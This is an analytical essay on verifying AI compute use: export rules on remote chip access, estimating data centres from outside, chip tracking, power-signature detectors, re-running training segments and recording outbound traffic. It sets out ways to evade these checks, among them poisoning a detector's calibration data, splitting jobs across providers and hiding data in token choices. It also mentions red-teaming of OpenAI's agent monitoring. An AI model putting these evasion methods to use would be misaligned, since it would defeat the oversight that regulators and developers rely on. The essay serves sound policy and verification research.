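On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a new rule on the remote use of chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another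 country under an American arms embargo. The same condition applies to anyone who later resells the chips or changes their use.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 at either 16-bit or 8-bit speed, so the measure avoids the ambiguity about precision in the revoked 2023 order. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster that the 2023 order would have covered. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would take five months to perform 10^25 operations.

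The rule adds together data centres that share work through a network, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing one facility into several on paper. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. When the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described remote access by Chinese developers, he named three countries, all among these five (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

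This is a licensing regime, but it should also produce some of the information that a register would. Exporters can send chips to American-owned data centres in the five countries without a licence if they report the transaction, so officials will receive a list of these shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is credible because a data centre that wants to stay competitive will need more chips. The applications will be declarations of a kind nobody has had to file before.

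The rule's weak point is the word "knows", because a seller in California has to find out whom a data centre in Johor is serving, and the data centre has to find out who stands behind its tenants. A cluster of 750 H100s draws about one megawatt, about as much as a few large supermarkets, so nobody could recognise a violation from outside the building. Officials will depend on contracts, payments and informants. The rule is barely two weeks old, so there are no results to judge yet, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

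### Finding a data centre from outside

Much larger sites are easier to observe. An operator that wants 100 megawatts normally has to ask a grid company for a connection, and the request often leads to a new substation. Planning files show the buildings, and air-pollution permits in the United States often list the backup generators. Companies also often announce their biggest projects. Epoch AI combines this material with satellite images to estimate the size of AI data centres and follow their construction.

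The images are most useful for showing the cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the coolers indicates how much power the chips can draw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image shows 200 coolers and each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, for a total of 300 megawatts. If a fifth of them are spares, the total drops to 240. If they are also a smaller model that removes only one megawatt each, it drops to 160.

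Estimating computing capacity from power is also uncertain. If 20,000 H100s need 25 megawatts, 240 megawatts would run about 190,000. Newer Nvidia chips do nearly twice as much work per watt, and older or less efficient ones do less. Coolers on a roof also do not prove that the chips have arrived.

These errors hardly matter for the largest sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, first among operating AI data centres, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Even if the true figure were half that, the site would draw several times the 125 megawatts needed by 100,000 H100s, the cluster size at which the 2023 order would have required a report.

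The errors matter more for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that the site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has enough power for about 750,000 H100s, and 7% of that is about 53,000. But Colossus 2 probably runs mostly newer chips, in which case Horinger would be equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s. An outside estimate like this could not settle whether the owner of such a site had to file under a rule like the 2023 order. Huawei's chips also use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work, so anyone who judged Horinger by its power draw, assuming Nvidia chips, would overestimate its computing capacity.

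Generating power on site does not necessarily hide a data centre from outsiders. In 2025 an environmental group published thermal images of 33 gas turbines giving off heat at the first Colossus site, in Memphis, when the company had applied for a permit for 15. The group had no official powers, but it could check what the company had declared against evidence the company did not control. However, it knew where to look because the site was already famous.

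The operators of a secret site would not announce it, and a small site inside another building needs no new substation. Image analysts must also choose which places to examine, so they tend to find sites that somebody has announced, in countries with open records. The catalogue accounted for only 15% of the world's leading AI chips, so this method misses many of them, although most of the rest are probably in ordinary, lawful buildings that nobody has tried to list. The world total is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a sales database that it builds from financial reports and company disclosures.

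Baker and colleagues distinguish finding hidden data centres from checking what known ones are doing. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to methods such as intelligence work and whistleblowers. That judgement seems right for a government determined to hide a site, but perhaps too harsh for a company in a country with public planning records, where a 100-megawatt site would be hard to keep secret for long.

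### Training spread over many smaller sites

All this assumes that a large training run needs a large building. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that this assumption is weakening. Researchers have greatly reduced how much data chips must exchange during training, so developers can increasingly spread one run over many small sites. Each site could fall below a reporting threshold and be too small to recognise from outside. Rahman is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI.

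Rahman built a simulation from published experiments and concluded that such training is feasible at the scale where the EU's duties begin, at about three times the cost of using one site. The cost rises much more steeply for larger runs, and the model is weaker than one trained with the same number of operations in a single cluster. The simulation goes well beyond the scale of the experiments, though Rahman expects that its assumptions understate performance and that the method will improve.

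A threefold cost would put off most companies, which have commercial reasons to build one efficient site and file a form. It might not put off someone avoiding a ban, and Chinese buyers have already paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips. Cluster thresholds would therefore keep most of their usefulness for learning about lawful industry but lose much of it for finding deliberate evaders.

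Rahman proposes requiring registration of clusters based on their memory as well as their speed, supported by chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection. However, lower or broader thresholds bring in more filers, and a list of 15 names that an official can read in full could grow to thousands. Tracking sales avoids part of this problem, because a chip appears in the seller's records regardless of the size of the site it goes to.

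### Chips beside presses and chemicals

The differences between AI chips and the things that governments have tried to register before do not all favour the authorities.

| | Drug precursors | Pill press | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A few dollars for a pack of cold medicine | $7,250 for a press in the CapsulCN case | About $25,000 for an H100 |
| Makers | Many, in many countries | Many | A few designers, with one main manufacturer |
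| Size | A parcel | Small models fit on a table | A card fits in a bag; a server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms |
| Power | None | An ordinary socket is enough for small models | About 1.25 kilowatts each in use |
| Servicing | None | Owners can replace worn parts | Frequent repairs in large clusters |
| Use from another country | Impossible | Impossible | Routine |

The small number of chip makers helps most with finding those who fail to file, because it makes a nearly complete list of first buyers possible, which was never the case for pill presses. Buyers also lack a good alternative to Nvidia for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the list has to extend beyond the chip makers to the companies that build and resell servers, because the diversion alleged in the Supermicro case happened at that stage.

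The high price of AI chips both hinders smuggling and makes it profitable. Few people can spend $250 million on 10,000 H100s, and payments of that size leave traces in bank records. But in one of Epoch AI's cases, 2,000 chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a margin large enough to pay for many front companies and false papers.

Power draw can reveal a large cluster but not a small one. The size of the equipment does little to hinder smuggling, since 2,000 chips weigh only about 32 tonnes even in complete servers, and a couple of lorries could carry them. Big clusters constantly need spare parts and software updates, but small repair firms in China already mend banned Nvidia chips, so losing the maker's servicing inconveniences owners more than it stops them.

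A developer can train a model remotely on chips that belong to somebody else in another country. None of the older goods can be used this way. A counterfeiter, for example, has to have the pill press in the room.

Officials also have fewer chances to notice a buyer of chips than a buyer of precursor chemicals. A methamphetamine producer has to buy more precursor for every batch, and each purchase could leave a record, whereas a developer can buy a cluster once and use it for years. If officials receive no record of that sale at the time, their next chance may not come until the developer buys replacement chips.

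## Methods for checking what AI developers declare

Sales records can show that a company bought AI chips, but not where the chips are now or what they have been computing. Suppose a developer declares that it has 10,000 H100s at one address and used them in June for a single training run of 10^25 operations. An inspector has to establish whether those are all of the developer's chips, whether they did the declared work and nothing else, and whether that work obeyed the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest.

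### Finding all the chips

A chip register could give each advanced chip an identity number at the factory and track the chip until it is scrapped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that such a register needs engineering work but no new science. A dishonest owner could still copy a number from one chip to another. Some engineers hope to identify each chip by tiny accidental differences in its circuits instead, but the security of this method needs more research.

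Inspectors also have to look at the chips, and Baker and colleagues propose tracing a random sample from the factory onwards. If the developer in the example has moved 100 of its 10,000 chips elsewhere, and an inspector asks to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors also install security cameras, because the owner could borrow chips for the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could start immediately. They also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can now spread training over many sites.

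The register would still miss chips already in use if their owners did not declare them, and it would list a front company like the one in the Supermicro case as an ordinary buyer.

A location check could replace some of the inspectors' visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken sets a maximum distance between the two. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. A chip in southern China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 13 milliseconds or so. Ordinary internet delays make a chip look further away than it is, so the servers have to be fairly close to the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*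 cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it from a chip can have a cheap computer in Singapore answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. An owner can also disconnect the chip, so the authority would have to treat a failure to answer as a reason to visit. Even if a chip is where it should be, a customer in another country may be using it.

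The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way of tracking advanced chips, through inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, states that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in this being true, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. The claim is still plausible because Nvidia's H100 chip already contains the kind of secure component that a location check needs.

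### Accounting for the chip-hours

Once the authority knows which chips there are, it can ask whether the declared work was enough to keep them busy. The 10,000 chips in the example had 7.2 million chip-hours available in June. The number that the declared work explains is:

H = D / (p × m)

D is the declared number of operations, p is the number one chip could perform in an hour at full speed, and m is the share of full speed the developer achieved. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If m is 40%, the declared run of 10^25 operations would use about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total, and repairs and idle time could easily account for the rest.

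The result depends heavily on m, which the inspector has to estimate. If the developer really achieved 50%, the run took only 5.6 million chip-hours, leaving another 1.4 million for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The inspector could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest developer that managed only 40% would seem unable to account for 1.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues prefer the strict assumption and would have inspectors help slower developers become more efficient. They report that 50% is already common in training, but that actual use across all kinds of AI work ranges from under 1% to about 90%.

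When a developer rents its chips, the best evidence of its chip-hours is the bill. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. A cloud company could warn the authority when a customer passed, say, half of a compute threshold, without reading the customer's data. The customer can avoid this warning by splitting the work among several companies. One analysis found that a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations could appear in the records as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22. To detect this, the authority would have to add up the bills across companies and know that the 58 customers were one. Bills are also much weaker evidence when the developer owns the data centre, because it writes both the bill and the declaration.

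### Listening to the power supply

Electrical sensors give an inspector a record that neither the developer nor the cloud company has written. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, inference (running a finished model to answer users) and idling. The method would flag anything that looked different, so it didn't depend on predicting how someone might disguise training. In one earlier experiment, a detector that had learned from examples of training caught only 43% of training disguised in a way those examples didn't include.

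The method worked well on that one chip. Over a test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, each between five seconds and four minutes long, inside ordinary inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is a poor basis for a rate, but at that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting.

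The monitor's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work, which come from the developer's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of all the recordings, the monitor sounded an alarm during almost all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. When idle time was missing from the recordings used to teach the model but present in those used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms. A developer could cause the same failure on purpose. Including 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level completely hid one of the test runs. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

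Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single power meter for a whole building could detect training instead. Chips training a model together alternate in unison between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such regular cycle. The detection software tracked this cycle even when its timing drifted, and it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of the eight methods tested for hiding training worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle wildly. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but monitoring over a whole day still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this method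 also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.

These figures come from simulated power data, in which the training run took 90% of the computing load's peak power. A run using 5% of a site would be much harder to detect. The method also works best at a site that has declared no training. If the developer in the example has declared a training run, the beat will be present anyway, and it does not show which model is being trained.

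### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can learn which model the chips trained by repeating part of the training. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through the run. The inspector chooses some segments of the run at random, and the developer supplies the code, the data and the checkpoints at the start and end of each segment. The inspector starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the computation on trusted machines, and compares the result with the second.

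Suppose that the developer declares n = 10,000 segments and that k of them are false, perhaps because the chips were training a different model at the time. If the inspector re-runs a random share s, each false segment escapes with a probability of 1 − s, so the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − (1 − s)^k

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of catching one if the inspector re-runs 1% | Chance if the inspector re-runs 5% |
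|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

An inspector who re-runs 1% of a run's segments will probably miss ten false ones, but those ten make up only a thousandth of the run, or 10^22 operations, which hardly matters for a threshold of 10^25. A developer who falsified 3% of the run would face a high risk of being caught. Re-running 1% takes 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in about three days at 40% of full speed. Those chips cost about $25 million, and the inspector could reuse them for the next developer.

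When there are very many records, the chance of finding a false one depends more on the number checked than on the share checked. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a billion.

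The figures in the table hold only if the inspector recognises a false segment after re-running it. Two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different results, because the chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the inspector must allow some difference. If the allowance is so large that only half of the false segments fail, the 63% in the table falls to 39%. If it is so small that one honest segment in a thousand fails, an inspector who re-runs 100 segments will accuse an honest developer about 10% of the time.

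A clever forger will also keep the number of false segments small. For example, the developer could join the records of two real training runs and present them as one. Only the join would be false, and a 1% sample would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues propose checking every segment for sudden jumps in the model, using a test that takes little computing power. A developer could also write "training" code that simply copies in a finished model hidden in the data. One way to detect this is to test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on, as a freshly trained model tends to. Another safeguard is to make the developer use the data in a random order that it did not choose. This does not work when a model generates its own training data as it goes, as happens in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Researchers have run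 only limited experiments on any of these defences.

Re-running also cannot find work that the developer left off the list, so it has to be combined with the accounting of chip-hours. The accounting limits how much time could have gone into unlisted work, and re-running shows that the listed work took up the rest.

### Whether the work obeyed the rule

If the rule is a compute threshold, the inspector can calculate the number of training operations from the model, data and code that the re-run has confirmed. Even a correct count can fail to identify a dangerous model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller one that stays below. A rule that covered only released models would not apply to the large one. Further training of an existing model is also hard to regulate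 by counting operations, because it often adds less than 1% to the model's compute.

Other rules concern what a model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with biological weapons. To check these, the inspector would run safety tests and would need to be sure of testing the same model that the developer trained and deployed. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted private testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to one another. Scher and Thiergart warn that safety tests are at an early stage, so an inspector could prove that a developer ran the right test on the right model and still not know whether the model was safe.

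### Recording what leaves the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose to detect hidden work by checking the data that leaves a data centre, since a secret training run is of little use unless its results get out. They would put a recording device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each batch of traffic, the device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but from which nobody can calculate the data. The inspector keeps the hashes and the developer keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the developer must produce the matching data and repeat the work in a secure facility to show that the declared model generated it.

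The developer fears that the device will pass secrets to the inspector, and the inspector fears that the developer will smuggle messages past it. The design therefore uses optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that give each side its own copy of the signal. When the device needs random numbers, each side contributes half, so neither controls the result. The device also rewrites the parts of each message where a sender could hide information, such as connection numbers, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

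Nobody has built one yet. The researchers wrote a Python simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. They argue that others have already built the individual parts at full speed, which is true of the optical splitters and the hashing, and they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. They estimate that a year's traffic from 100,000 chips answering users around the clock would fill about 1,260 petabytes and cost €22.5 million in hard drives, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The real figure should be much lower because they deliberately chose wasteful assumptions.

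The main weakness is that the developer could hide data in ordinary answers. A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, and the developer could use those choices as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would still get through after checking. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak would shrink almost to nothing if inspectors could reproduce every answer exactly, and some developers have recently published software that makes this possible. But the device could never stop a hidden model that works inside the data centre and needs to send out only a few sentences, such as the answer to a research question.

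### Security hardware on the chips

Chips could also keep their own records. In the most ambitious designs, each chip would count its operations and sign a certificate for every piece of work, so that an inspector could read the history directly instead of inferring it from power use or traffic. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but Nvidia made them for engineers to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. A stronger design puts a guard processor beside the chip in a sealed case that erases the secrets stored inside if anyone opens it.

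An inspector who relies on the chip must trust hardware owned by the developer being inspected, and the security record of such hardware is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia sold in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop new designs, according to an estimate that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, and it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

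Devices between the chips are easier to add to existing equipment, but a recorder on a single connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a sample.

How much this matters depends on who is checking. Baker and colleagues consider two rival governments, each of which may suspect the other of ordering its chip makers and cloud companies to lie. An American authority checking an American developer could usually trust Nvidia's counters and a cloud company's bills, because those companies would gain little from a customer's violation and could face prosecution for covering it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that it is enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and to ensure that tampering by a government leaves traces. Someone with a specialised laboratory can alter a few chips by hand, but not many thousands.

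### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if someone inside the company reported violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. The lower figure is the more useful warning, because people in the same company do not decide independently, and a developer with something to hide will choose loyal staff and tell them little. Fewer people will need to know as AI systems take over more of the work.

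Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make employees more likely to expose a false declaration. The authority could show them parts of the company's declaration in confidence and ask whether these match what they know, since a technician may know how many racks are in a building without knowing that anyone has lied about the number. All relevant employees would periodically visit the inspectors' office for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. The authority could also pay whistleblowers, as America's financial regulator, the SEC, does. It awarded them $600 million in 2023, at 10% to 30% of the fines that their information helped to produce. One of the better uses of a register may be to give employees specific claims to contradict.

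### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have recently chosen to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

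It is unclear whether any of them can see total compute use. At OpenAI, that depends on what each agreed scope covers. Someone with an employee's access could probably see lists of training jobs, which would be more than New York's disclosure statement will require. But to confirm that the lists were complete, they would also need purchase records, cloud contracts and the logs of every cluster, which few employees ever see.

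In an earlier exercise with such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No filing would have revealed the gap, because no law requires developers to report it. The researchers were not looking for undeclared training, however.

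The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. An examiner works for the government, can demand documents, and reports to an agency that can punish the bank. METR has no such powers, and a company that gave it access voluntarily can presumably withdraw that access. The developers who volunteer are also unlikely to be the ones with the most to hide.

### What is ready now

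*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by readiness. The table leaves out most of the enforcement tools.

| Readiness | Methods | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections, cloud billing records, trade data, coarse power readings | Staff, legal powers, a way to combine records |
| A few years of engineering | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers | A mandate and cooperation between companies |
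| Needs research | Operation counters in chips, proof that a training run took place as declared, certificates signed by chips | Working prototypes that resist attack |
| Speculative | Large training runs that need electronic approval from several governments | A design |

The methods in the top two rows mostly locate chips and identify their users, while nearly all the methods that establish what the chips computed are further down. Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They expected that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but that a determined violator would evade the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work at the time, and they found only a few million dollars of funding. Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods needed years of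 research, but they noted that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

The experiments of late 2026 are more encouraging, mainly for sensors. A detector caught every hidden burst on a real chip, but the chip was running a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading one, and nobody was adjusting the disguise in response to the detector. A trial in a working data centre, with a separate team paid to cheat, would give an authority much stronger evidence.

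### Trade secrets and surveillance

To re-run a training segment, an inspector needs the model, the data and the code, which are the most valuable things an AI company owns. Baker and colleagues propose re-running it in a room that both sides guard. The inspector would supply the computers, and the developer would control what left the room, which would be little more than a yes or a no. A list of who owns which chips is much less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

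The traffic recorder would also put users' privacy at risk. A developer would have to keep a year of people's conversations with its models so that it could produce any of them on demand, and a thief could steal that archive or a court could order its disclosure. The inspector would hold only hashes, but very short texts can be recovered from their hashes by guessing. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could find any phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month by trying the likely ones, so they would hash longer stretches of text.

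Governments could misuse these tools. An authority that knows which company runs what on which chips also knows what its critics and foreign rivals are working on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the same hardware lets the authority switch chips off remotely, countries that import them will see a threat to their sovereignty. Separating checking from control is safer, for example by having location checks report only a region and giving the authority no power to disable anything.

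Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to owners of thousands of chips, which leaves out university laboratories and home computers. The limit protects privacy and keeps the work manageable. It also leaves a gap that will grow, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Closing that gap would mean inspecting many more people who have done nothing wrong.
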